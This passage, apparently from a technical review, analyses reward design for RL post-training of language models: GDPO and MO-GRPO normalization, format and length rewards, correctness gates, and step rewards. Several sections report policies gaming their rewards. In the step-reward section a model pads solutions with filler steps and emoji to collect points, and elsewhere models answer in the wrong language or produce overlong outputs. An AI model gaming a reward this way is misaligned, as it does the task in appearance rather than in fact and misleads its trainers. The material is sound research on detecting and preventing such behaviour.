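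Most of these conditions are single runs, and the prediction reward differs from a format bonus in that it kept varying within groups while the policy was going wrong. A reward for stating confidence, which the policy soon earned on almost every output, did not cause a collapse. A simple format bonus is probably similar, because it stops influencing training once all outputs have the format. A graded style score that always leaves room for improvement is closer to the prediction reward, and therefore more dangerous.

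### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026, changes the order of the operations:

1. For each prompt, it normalizes each reward by that reward's own mean and standard deviation in the group.
2. It multiplies the results by the developer's weights and adds them.
3. It normalizes the totals over the whole batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

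For two rewards, the advantage before the third step is

$$A = w_1\,\frac{r_1 - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + w_2\,\frac{r_2 - \text{mean}(r_2)}{\text{std}(r_2)}$$

Liu and colleagues motivate this with a group of two outputs and two binary rewards of equal weight. In the first case, the first output earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the sums are (0, 1). In the second case, the first output still earns neither but the second earns both, so the sums are (0, 2). GRPO gives the outputs advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071 in both cases, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference in size. GDPO gives the same values in the first case, but in the second each reward contributes ±0.7071, so the advantages become −1.4142 and +1.4142 and earning two rewards counts for more than earning one.

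Another example from Liu and colleagues doesn't work. Three outputs earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every sum is 1 and GRPO gives every output zero advantage. They write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages here, but the second reward is one minus the first, so with equal weights the normalized values cancel too.

In the group of eight wrong outputs, GDPO with a format weight of 0.1 gives advantages of ±0.1 before the batch step, while an evenly split correctness reward elsewhere in the batch gives ±1. The weight again sets how much format counts relative to correctness, because GDPO applies it after normalization. If a developer instead writes the bonus as 0.1 in the reward function and leaves the GDPO weights at 1, normalization removes the 0.1 in every group, including those where plain GRPO would have preserved it.

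Four months earlier, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same per-reward normalization, with equal weights and no batch step. It shows that in GRPO, when rewards are uncorrelated and groups are large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy mostly learns the second reward. Normalizing each reward separately makes both correlations about 0.71.

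In their translation experiments, they trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more, and the GRPO-trained model raised it from 0.67 to 0.90, partly by answering in English. A judge model preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. Normalizing each reward separately raised that to 68.8%. Keeping the rewards combined but not dividing by the standard deviation gave 42.6%, since the raw scales were still unequal.

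When Ichihara and colleagues repeated the task in Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% with separate normalization. After they added a large penalty for the wrong language, the shares fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge's preference rates were 71.5% and 74.0%, respectively. Most of the difference between the methods disappeared once readability could no longer make up for using the wrong language. Fixed scales estimated before training worked nearly as well as normalizing within each group, so much of the benefit seems to come from putting the rewards on comparable scales.

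### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on a task from *ToolRL* (2025), in which a model learns to call software tools. The correctness reward depends on the tool names, parameter names and parameter values. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four outputs per prompt, and evaluated them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. They averaged the results over five runs.

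| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures for both models, but on the 3B model it led by only 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of format. The 0% is more surprising, because Wang's agent avoided the collapse when it trained without the division from the start, whereas this model lost the little formatting it had begun with.

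Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. The first example suggests another explanation, though they didn't test it. Without the division, a format reward of 1 is small next to a correctness reward that spans 6 points. With the division, the format reward has its full strength whenever the outputs in a group are equally correct. The amplification that ruined Wang's agents may have taught this model the format. *SAW* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. In equal-weight GRPO training on ToolRL, correctness levels off quickly while format keeps changing, so the supposedly easy reward is not learned first in this setting.

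*Two is better than one* (2026) provides separate evidence for GDPO's normalization. It trains Qwen2.5-1.5B on two rewards derived from the model's own outputs instead of verified answers. With everything else fixed, adding the rewards before normalizing them, rather than after, lowered accuracy on two math benchmarks and a general knowledge benchmark, and the gap widened after step 160.

### What happens to a rare reward

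Separate normalization strengthens a rare reward in the groups where it occurs. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a successful output's advantage under a binary reward as the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. If four of eight outputs succeed, the advantage is 1, and if one succeeds, it is √7 = 2.65. In a group of eight with one correct output and four well-formatted ones, including the correct one, correctness and format each raise an output's advantage by 1.44 under an equal-weight sum. Under GDPO, before the batch step, correctness raises it by 3.02 and format by 2.00.

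In groups without any correct output, however, the correctness reward still contributes nothing, and the format reward keeps its full strength unless the developer has given it a small weight. At a 5% success rate, two groups in three have no correct output. A rare reward therefore has a strong effect in a few groups and none in the rest.

The few successes may also be due to luck. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* notes that an output that is correct by chance gets the same large advantage as one that is correct through reasoning. *RAGEN-2* (2026) uses a bound on the error of the update to make the related point that dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies noise in the rewards.

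The rarer reward may not be the more important one. Suppose four of eight outputs are correct, and the only output with an unusual layout is wrong. With equal weights, that output gets −1 for correctness and +2.65 for layout, a total of +1.65. Each correct output gets +1 and −0.38, a total of +0.62. Without normalization, that output and each correct output would all total 1. In groups of eight, correct outputs are guaranteed to score higher than wrong ones only if the weight of a binary layout reward is below about 0.66 times the correctness weight.

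*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, raises the same objection. In its example, one attempt scores 8 on its goal but violates a safety rule, and GDPO could give it a higher advantage than a safe attempt that scores 5. Ichihara and colleagues concede that equal weighting can be a problem when objectives differ in priority, as with safety and style.

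A correctness gate removes this kind of compensation. If only correct outputs can receive the layout reward, no wrong output can score higher than a correct one on either reward, so correct outputs have the higher total for any positive weights. Liu and colleagues combined the two methods in their math experiments by making the length reward depend on correctness.

### Verma's failed runs

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports four attempts to use per-reward normalization for an agent that answers questions by searching over several turns. Verma calls the method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization (GDPO) and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's method, which has the same abbreviation. Verma's method normalizes five rewards separately within each group: answer accuracy (measured by F1, the word overlap with a reference answer), grounding in the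 retrieved text, cost, redundancy, and a penalty on actions. Verma compares it with an earlier run, v5, which combined the five rewards into one gated reward and used a clipping method to keep the policy's outputs varied.

| Run | Change | Outcome | Verma's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five separately normalized rewards | Failed; best result not measured | Dilution across rewards |
| G2 | Rewards for search strategy | Unstable, crashed | Conflict between rewards |
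| G3 | Gated strategy rewards | Out of memory near step 213, no learning | Implementation, and no gain |
| G4 | Budgeted marginal utility | No learning by about step 250 | Diluted accuracy signal |

Verma calls this a clean negative result and attributes it to correlation between the rewards. Good searches tend to be better grounded but also cost more, so in Verma's account the separately normalized signals contradict each other. Correlation alone can't explain the result, because rewards that rise together still reinforce each other after normalization, and accuracy and a cost penalty oppose each other even in a plain sum. Separate normalization changes their relative size, making a mild cost penalty as strong as accuracy unless the penalty has a small weight.

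The diagnosis of dilution is more convincing. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, five uncorrelated rewards with equal weights each have a correlation of 0.45 with the advantage, so accuracy accounts for a fifth of its variance. Verma's advice to grant the auxiliary rewards only when the answer is correct, instead of normalizing them alongside correctness, follows from this. Correcting for correlation wouldn't restore accuracy's priority. *CorrGRPO* (2026) makes such a correction, but when applied on top of GDPO, it multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same factor, which leaves the balance between the rewards unchanged.

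The four runs are weak evidence against NVIDIA's method. One crashed, one ran out of memory, and one has no measured result. The runs also changed the rewards, and the baseline differed from G1 in both its gate and its normalization. Verma doesn't describe a batch-wise step, and Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without one. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses NVIDIA's version, including the batch-wise step, to train a search agent, so Verma's results don't settle whether the method suits retrieval.

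In the runs, the number of search turns per episode rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward collapsed. As a rule of thumb from these runs, Verma suggests treating a rise to 1.5 times the usual number as a warning.

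## Experiments that pay for format whether or not the answer is right

When every attempt in a group is wrong, group normalization lets even a tiny format bonus determine the whole update. How much harm this does depends on what a policy learns from format points, and the simplest way to find out is to train one on format reward alone.

### Format as the only reward in math

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, with different rewards. One run gave a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference. Another gave 1 for any output with valid mathematics in a box, so a boxed 7 earned the full reward even if 7 was wrong. Both runs used 17,000 problems, mostly from competitions, and eight outputs per prompt.

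The format-only run and the correctness-reward run improved equally fast for about the first 15 steps, measured by the average of three math benchmarks. Xin and colleagues attribute about 85% of the total improvement to this phase. The format-only run then stayed flat to step 100. The researchers call the divergence after step 15 significant, but the 7B model ended at 51.6% with the format reward and 53.0% with the correctness reward. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single problem on it moves the average by 1.1 points.

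The gap was much wider for some other models. The last column shows how much of the correctness run's gain the format-only run achieved.

| Model | Before | Correctness only | Format only | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama 3.1) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 59% |
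| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 44% |

Some researchers suspect that the training data for the Qwen2.5 models included the usual benchmark problems, so Xin and colleagues also tested the 7B model on three benchmarks they consider uncontaminated. Its score rose from 5.2% to 16.3% with the correctness reward and to 14.6% with the format reward, so memorized answers probably don't explain the result.

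A separate measurement on 500 competition problems suggests that the format reward mostly taught the model to present answers it could already find in a valid format. Before training, 87.3% of the 7B model's outputs passed the format check and 61.7% were correct. If every correct output passed the check, about 71% of the valid outputs were correct. Format-only training raised the valid share to 96.3% and accuracy to 70.1%. At the earlier success rate, the extra valid outputs alone would have raised accuracy to 68.1%, which accounts for 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained. The correctness reward raised the valid share almost as much, to 95.0%, but accuracy reached 74.0%, or about 78% of valid outputs.

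Xin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from giving each model 64 attempts per problem. The untrained 7B model and the format-only model each solved 94.0% of the 500 problems at least once. They also got nearly the same result without reinforcement learning, reaching 71.3% accuracy by repeatedly training the model to imitate its own correctly formatted outputs. They warn that the method needs a base model with strong latent ability.

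The choice of auxiliary reward matters, as the results of adding a length reward show. In one version, the length reward peaked at half the maximum length, and only correctly formatted outputs could earn it. This put a parse gate on the length reward, but nothing checked the answer. The 7B model reached 56.8% with this reward, above the correctness run, although across the six models the reward won three comparisons and lost three. Xin and colleagues didn't run the same length reward without the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

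They also tried an earlier recipe that adds a correctness reward of 1 to a reward that rises with length up to the maximum. By step 54, 52.9% of outputs were cut off at the length limit, and performance dropped severely. A wrong output of maximum length could earn as much as a very short correct one. Unlike a format reward, the length reward also didn't level off before the limit.

### A format-only run that ruined the model

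A small open testbed for comparing ways to measure accuracy produced a very different result. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on 100 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset. The prompt asked for step-by-step work and a final answer inside answer tags. Each of three runs used eight outputs per prompt and a different reward:

| Reward | Share with right format | Accuracy |
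|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correctness only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

An output counts as correct in the accuracy column if its last number equals the reference answer. The correctness reward required only that the reference number appear somewhere in the output.

The format-only run lost nearly nine-tenths of its accuracy. The experimenter points out that once every output has the format, all advantages are zero and nothing protects accuracy any longer. That explains why accuracy didn't recover, but not why it fell, because it was already down to 0.060 by step 20, and the outputs had still differed in format until then.

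An ungated sum with 70% of the weight on correctness avoided the damage. Accuracy rose almost as much as it did without a format reward, and the model mostly learned the format too. By the lenient measure, accuracy reached about 0.46 under the sum and 0.50 under correctness alone, so the format reward may have lowered accuracy slightly. With one run per reward and 50 evaluation problems, the difference could also be due to chance.

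The correctness-only run shows the opposite neglect. The lenient reward didn't depend on the tags, and the model almost stopped writing them.

### What each answer extractor measured and taught

Since these results depend on how a program finds the answer, the experimenter compared three extraction rules on 500 outputs. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each output and identified its actual answer. Its readings matched hand labels on 48 of 50 outputs, and the two disagreements were labeling errors.

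In the next table, precision is the share of a rule's accepted outputs that were correct, and recall is the share of correct outputs that the rule accepted. F1 combines the two. The last column gives the accuracy, according to the same judge, of a model trained with that rule as its reward. The untrained model scored 0.46.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
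| Reference number anywhere | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.46 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.32 |
| Number inside answer tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 0.48 |

The lenient rule accepted wrong outputs when the right number happened to appear in the working. The tag rule was so strict that it rejected 96 of the 140 correct outputs. The last-number rule was the most accurate, but training with it produced the worst model.

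That reversal is weak evidence against accurate rewards. The difference between 0.46 and 0.32 is only seven problems out of 50, and these scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. The order changed when the experimenter sampled outputs as in training and graded them with the last-number rule. The model trained with the lenient rule then scored 0.343, the one trained with the last-number rule 0.325 and the one trained with the tag rule 0.282, compared with 0.265 before training.

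The run with the tag rule is more informative because its reward contains a parse gate on the tags. The share of outputs with the right format rose from 0.417 to 0.890, although format had no separate reward. Accuracy by the tag rule rose from 0.100 to 0.270, but the last-number score barely moved, so most of the gain came from putting tags around answers the model was already giving.

### Why the two format-only runs ended so differently

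Several differences between the experiments could explain why only one of the two models collapsed.

The most important difference is probably how much the grader depended on the format. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, the format reward taught the model to finish with a readable answer in the box, where the prompt required it, so outputs that had previously failed because they lacked a clear answer could now count as correct. In the testbed, the last-number rule could find an answer without tags, so learning the tags could raise measured accuracy only a little but could lower it a lot.

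Qwen2.5-Math-7B also started with a higher rate of valid outputs, 87% compared with 44% for the small model. At 87%, all eight outputs are valid in about a third of groups (0.873⁸), and those groups produce no update toward the format reward. At 44%, this almost never happens, so nearly every group pushed the small model further toward the format. The small model also had far less mathematical ability. In Xin and colleagues' table, the value of a format reward varies greatly between models, even at 7 or 8 billion parameters.

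Measurement error may account for some of the fall to 0.025. The 500 outputs used to validate the last-number rule were 28% correct, so they didn't come from the collapsed model. If that model wrote a stray number after its answer, the rule would have marked a correct output wrong. No run varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### How much format reward is too much

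In practice, a correctness reward usually accompanies the format reward, so developers have to decide how much weight to give each. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence from program generation. The model has to turn a written description of a dynamic programming problem into a program that computes the answer. In these problems, each decision affects later ones, such as how much stock a warehouse should order each week.

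Zhou and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on worked examples, then applied GRPO with about 8,100 verified problems. Their "format" reward is more substantial than a reward for tags. A program earns 0.2 if it runs and returns a valid result, and another 0.8 if the result is correct. They tested the model on 132 textbook problems and also varied the format weight:

| Training | Solved |
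|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 34.1% (45 of 132) |
| GRPO, no format reward | 41.7% (55) |
| GRPO, format weight 0.2 (main recipe) | 58.3% (77) |
| GRPO, format weight 0.5 | 48.5% (64) |

Too much format reward lowered accuracy, but the model with a weight of 0.5 still solved nine more problems than the one without any. On a test of this size, that difference could be due to chance. The main recipe solved 22 more problems than the run without a format reward, which is harder to attribute to chance.

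The order condition doesn't explain why a weight of 0.5 would be too high. A correct program has to run, so it always earns the format reward as well and scores above every wrong program at any weight. What changes is the treatment of the wrong ones. Suppose that one of eight programs is correct, five run but give a wrong answer, and two don't run. If the two weights always add up to 1, the advantages are:

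| Program | Format weight 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.65 | +2.54 | +1.88 |
| Runs, wrong answer | −0.38 | −0.17 | +0.21 |
| Doesn't run | −0.38 | −0.85 | −1.46 |

At a weight of 0.2, training discourages broken programs most and wrong ones slightly. At 0.5, it makes the five wrong programs more likely, because they score above the group's average. In this group, training starts to favor wrong programs once the weight passes one-third. Zhou and colleagues warn more generally that too large an intermediate reward may lead the model to settle for programs that look plausible but solve the wrong problem.

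Some reward for programs that run is useful because it gives the model something to learn from when no attempt is correct. A program with a wrong answer may still contain a correct part, such as the right recurrence with a mistake in the indexing. Unlike most rewards for tags or layout, a reward for running encourages a real step toward a program that works.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* casts more doubt on tuning the weight. It analyzes GRPO and finds that the safe weight varies from prompt to prompt, and that a mixed set of prompts may have no single safe weight above zero. In its experiments, changing the weights changed when the auxiliary reward took over but not where training ended up. Both findings can hold if a run stops before the takeover. Zhou and colleagues' sweep shows which weight gave the best model for the amount of training they did, and the best weight for a longer run could be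 lower.

### Evidence in favor of simple format rewards

*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) offers the strongest case for adding format points. The method trains one model on many prompt templates at once. Some templates require thinking and answer tags, others a separate section in which the model checks its work, and others only a boxed answer. Each template has its own format reward between 0 and 1, in addition to a binary accuracy reward. For tagged templates, each required tag typically adds a quarter of the format reward if it appears exactly once, regardless of tag order.

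They trained three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 8,523 competition problems, with eight outputs per prompt. The method did better than GRPO and a widely used variant of it on all three. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, the best checkpoint answered 51.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for GRPO. But this comparison changes both the templates and the format rewards, so it doesn't separate their effects.

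In an ablation on the same model, Lu and colleagues kept the templates but rewarded only accuracy. The model performed worse throughout and collapsed at about step 1,500, whereas with format rewards it kept improving past step 2,000. Outputs from the accuracy-only run show that the model largely ignored the instructions and wrote free-form solutions whatever the template. The format rewards apparently helped by keeping the outputs varied, which is a different benefit from making answers parseable.

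This result counts against a strict reading of the order condition. If the two rewards are added, a wrong answer with perfect tags earns 1, as much as a correct boxed answer with no tags. The model still improved in training, probably because the tags are quick to learn. The length reward that kept rising had the same maximum relative to correctness, but training with it failed.

In a short appendix on format rewards, Lu and colleagues report that simple additive ones often worked best, while complicated conditions and pattern matching could reduce accuracy or cause an early collapse. Their example of a harmful condition is a rule that gives the format reward only if fewer than 70 characters follow the boxed answer, which they introduced to stop the model from adding gibberish at the end. Neither this rule nor the format rewards they list for their templates check whether the answer is correct.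 They compared loose format checks with restrictive ones, not a sum with a correctness gate, so their result isn't evidence against correctness gates. They also give no scores for the comparison.

### What a gate would have changed

Verma draws the opposite lesson from a model that earned format points while failing the problems, and again recommends a correctness gate. The gate would certainly have removed the reward in the testbed's format-only run, but so would any reward that included correctness. The testbed's weighted sum was enough to prevent the collapse.

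The same fix might have harmed Zhou and colleagues' model. Every correct program runs, so giving the format reward only to correct programs would make the total reward 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 for each correct program and 0 for all others. This is the reward in the run without a format weight, so that run was equivalent to a gated one, although none of these experiments was designed to test a gate. It solved 41.7% of the problems, fewer than the run with the ungated reward. The useful part of the format reward was the credit for incorrect programs that ran, which a correctness gate would have withheld.

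The equivalence only holds for formats that a correct output must have. A correct answer can lack thinking tags, a tidy layout or helpful comments, so a gated reward for these still teaches the format on problems the model solves. The testbed's tags were optional in this way, since its lenient reward accepted answers without them. The testbed compared no format reward with one given for every well-formatted output, but no run gave the same 0.3 only when the answer was also correct.

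## Experiments with gates in math training

A length reward allows a more direct test of a gate than Zhou and colleagues' programs did, because a correct answer can be long or short.

Liu and colleagues ran this test on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters. They trained it for 500 steps on competition-level problems, with 16 outputs per prompt. A correct answer earned 1, and a separate length reward had a weight of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In half the runs, any output of at most 4,000 tokens earned the length reward, while in the other half the output also had to be correct. They ran each setting with both GRPO and GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, giving eight pairs of runs that differ only in the gate.

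The table shows the runs with the highest and lowest weights. "Too long" is the share of outputs over 4,000 tokens, and the averages cover five math benchmarks.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME too long | Average accuracy | Average too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, no gate, weight 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO, no gate, weight 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 68.8% | 2.1% |
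| GRPO, gate, weight 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GRPO, gate, weight 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 70.6% | 20.2% |
| GDPO, no gate, weight 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, no gate, weight 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| GDPO, gate, weight 1 | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| GDPO, gate, weight 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

### What the length gate bought

Without the gate, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues base their warning about easy rewards on this result, but AIME accuracy under GRPO rose as the weight fell, from 50.2% to 51.2%, 52.1% and then 53.3%.

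At a weight of 1, the gate also raised GRPO's AIME accuracy to 53.3%. The smallest ungated weight did at least as well, with a sixth as many overlong answers. With the gate, accuracy fell by about a point on MATH, AMC and OlympiadBench and stayed the same on Minerva, which left the average unchanged.

With GDPO at the same weight, it did much better. AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, which is higher than before training, while still only 12.3% of answers were overlong, compared with 85.6% for the untrained model. Accuracy stayed at 93.9% on MATH and slipped from 53.8% to 53.4% on Minerva.

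The gated run had higher average accuracy in seven of the eight pairs, by 1.6 to 2.2 points, with GRPO at a weight of 1 the exception. The gated run also produced more overlong answers in all eight. Because each setting has only one reported training run and AIME has 30 problems, the consistency of the accuracy gains across pairs is better evidence for the gate than any single AIME score or the exact size of any gain.

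No run used an ungated weight below 0.25 or dropped the length reward, so a small enough ungated weight might have achieved the same accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether the gate is a better way to combine the rewards or just a strong way to relax the length limit.

### Why the long answers came back

The arithmetic is the same as for policies X and Y, with long attempts in place of X and short ones in place of Y. Suppose a short attempt at a hard problem succeeds 10% of the time and a long one 30%. At a weight of 1, the short attempt averages 1.1 under the sum and the long one 0.3, so the policy gets more reward by stopping early, even though it will usually be wrong. Under the gate, the short attempt averages 0.2 and the long one 0.3, so the long attempt scores higher. On an easy problem, with success rates of 90% and 95%, the gate still favors the short attempt, by 1.8 to 0.95.

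The results and training curves are consistent with this. With gated GRPO at a weight of 1, 29.2% of answers were too long on AIME, compared with 2.7% on MATH, where the model solves more than 90% of problems. Liu and colleagues report that the gate kept the policy from quickly maximizing the length reward at the start of training, and that correctness dipped only slightly before recovering.

The value of the extra accuracy depends on why the developer wants short answers. The evaluation allowed up to 32,000 tokens, so it counted a correct answer of 10,000 tokens as correct, but that answer would be useless in an application that cuts off every output at 4,000 tokens. Gated GDPO had 57.7% accuracy on AIME and 12.3% overlong answers, so between 45.4% and 57.7% of its answers were both correct and short enough. Without the gate, that share was between 52.9% and 53.1%. The ungated model could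 therefore be better for a developer with a strict limit.

Once the gate is in place, lowering the length weight doesn't always steadily increase the share of overlong answers, although Liu and colleagues write that it does. The increase was steady for GRPO, but for GDPO the share on AIME jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% when the weight was first lowered, to 0.75, and then hardly changed with further reductions.

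### Padding solutions to collect step rewards

Unlike a pass-or-fail length limit, a reward for reasoning steps can keep growing as the policy writes more of them. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that this can cause serious problems. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with a correctness reward, then added scores from learned reward models. One model scored the whole solution, and another scored each step. The step-scoring model was trained on examples that labeled a step correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer.

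| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% |
| Correctness + score for the whole solution | 30.57% |
| Correctness + step scores | 11.16% |
| Correctness + step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correctness + step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correctness + step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The score for the whole solution made no difference, probably because the correctness reward already provided the same information more accurately. The step scores made the model much worse. The 11.16% comes from the first of five passes through the data, because performance fell further after that.

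The policy had learned to write many short steps that were harmless but useless. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it produced steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. Later outputs contained steps of a single word or an emoji. The example solution collected a total reward of about 146, while a correct answer was worth 5. Because the reward for steps had no upper limit, enough extra steps could outweigh any fixed reward for correctness.

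Gao and colleagues fixed the problem by limiting the total reward instead of adding a gate. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step can lower the total but never raise it. Their Delta method gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. These differences cancel when added up, leaving only the first step's score, which is at most 1. A wrong solution can still get up to 1 point, but a correct one gets at least 5.

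The best version beat the correctness-only reward by less than a point, so the main achievement was to make step scores harmless. A correctness gate alone would have removed the incentive to pad wrong solutions, but if a correct solution earns the sum of its step scores, the policy can still increase its reward by padding the solutions it gets right. The step reward therefore also needs a limit.

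### Step rewards for correct answers only

StructReward has both a gate and a limit. It rewards steps that match a reference solution only when the final answer is correct. The policy boxes an intermediate result at each step, and a program compares these results in order with the reference solution's checked steps. Each reference step can match only once, and the score is the share of the policy's steps that match.

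Padding therefore lowers the reward. A correct solution with four matching steps and a consistent final answer earns 1.21. If the policy inserts four filler steps, only half the steps match and the reward falls to 0.78.

The gate also keeps a wrong solution with mostly matching steps from outscoring a correct one in this formula. Suppose a solution has five steps, of which the first four match and the last contains a mistake that makes the answer wrong. Without the gate, it would score 0.79, more than twice the 0.35 for a correct solution that takes an unusual route. With the gate, it scores only the 0.10 for format.

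Li and colleagues didn't test what happens without the gate, however. They trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, and compared each with the model they started from:

| Model size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 50.8% | 54.4% |
| 4B | 60.3% | 64.4% |
| 8B | 66.2% | 70.6% |

These are averages over four benchmarks. Between the two measurements, the models also learned from 5,000 worked solutions, practiced judging their own outputs and learned to find errors that a stronger model had planted in correct solutions. For the 4B model, removing only the planted errors lowered the average from 64.4% to 63.0%, and removing only the judging practice lowered it to 63.5%. Both reduced versions kept the gated reward. No run rewarded correctness alone or gave the step reward for wrong answers, so the gains can't be attributed to the gate. Li and colleagues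 report one run per setting and say they don't treat small differences as statistically significant.

When all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, only the format reward can still vary between them. The step scores, which might distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a nonsensical one, contribute nothing in that case.

### Step scores when every attempt fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, turn the gate around. They use step scores only in groups where every answer is wrong:

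1. The policy writes eight outputs for a problem, and the verifier marks each one right or wrong.
2. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the step scores.
3. If all the answers are right, the group has no effect on the reward-driven update.
4. If all the answers are wrong, a process reward model scores every step. Each step is credited with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same output.
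5. The algorithm subtracts the average credit of all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in a step receives the result as its advantage.

Good steps in a failed attempt can thus become more likely, but a high step score is never weighed against a correct answer to the same problem. The fallback applies to many problems. Before training, the 1.5B model in the experiment earned no reward on 45.6% of the MATH problems, and after one pass of GRPO it still earned none on 39.9%.

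The paper reports accuracy on six benchmarks after training on MATH. Averaging the six scores for the 1.5B model gives:

| Training | Reward used | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Verifier | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | Verifier | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores | Process reward model | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with gate | Verifier, or process model if all fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without its gate | Process reward model | 21.7% |
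| VeriGate | Verifier, or process model if all fail | 27.8% |

Both ways of using the step scores do much better with the gate, and without it both end up below plain GRPO. But the ungated versions contain no correctness reward at all. The comparison therefore shows that a process reward model is a poor replacement for a verifier, but it doesn't test whether a gate works better than adding the step scores to a correctness reward.

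Agrawal and colleagues make a closer comparison in the appendix, where they add the correctness reward to every step score without a gate, using weights from 0 to 1. Raising the weight did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. This favors the gate, but a much larger weight might have done better, since the largest one tested made a correct answer worth only about as much as a perfect score on each step.

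The gate also seems to matter more than treating each step separately. Multiplying an output's step scores into one number removes the distinction between good and bad steps, but with the gate, this version still came within about a point of the full method. Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation and uses no step scores, came almost as close.

Agrawal and colleagues report improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model. These figures average the relative gains on each benchmark. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. On the smaller model, roughly 70% of the gain came from AMC. On the larger one, AIME accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, or from two problems solved to three, and that one extra problem accounts for about 8 points of the 12% average. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs or test the larger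 model without the gate.

Another experiment used only the 2,969 MATH problems on which all of the 1.5B model's attempts had failed, so the verifier provided little of the training signal and the step scores supplied most of it. The step scores clearly helped in this setting. VeriGate averaged 24.7% on the six benchmarks and the ungated product 23.4%, compared with 14.9% for GRPO.

They could also still be exploited. After training on the product, outputs averaged 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but only 0.03 from an independent one. With VeriGate, the scores were 0.20 and 0.14, a much smaller gap. The verifier accepted fewer than 2% of the outputs in either case.

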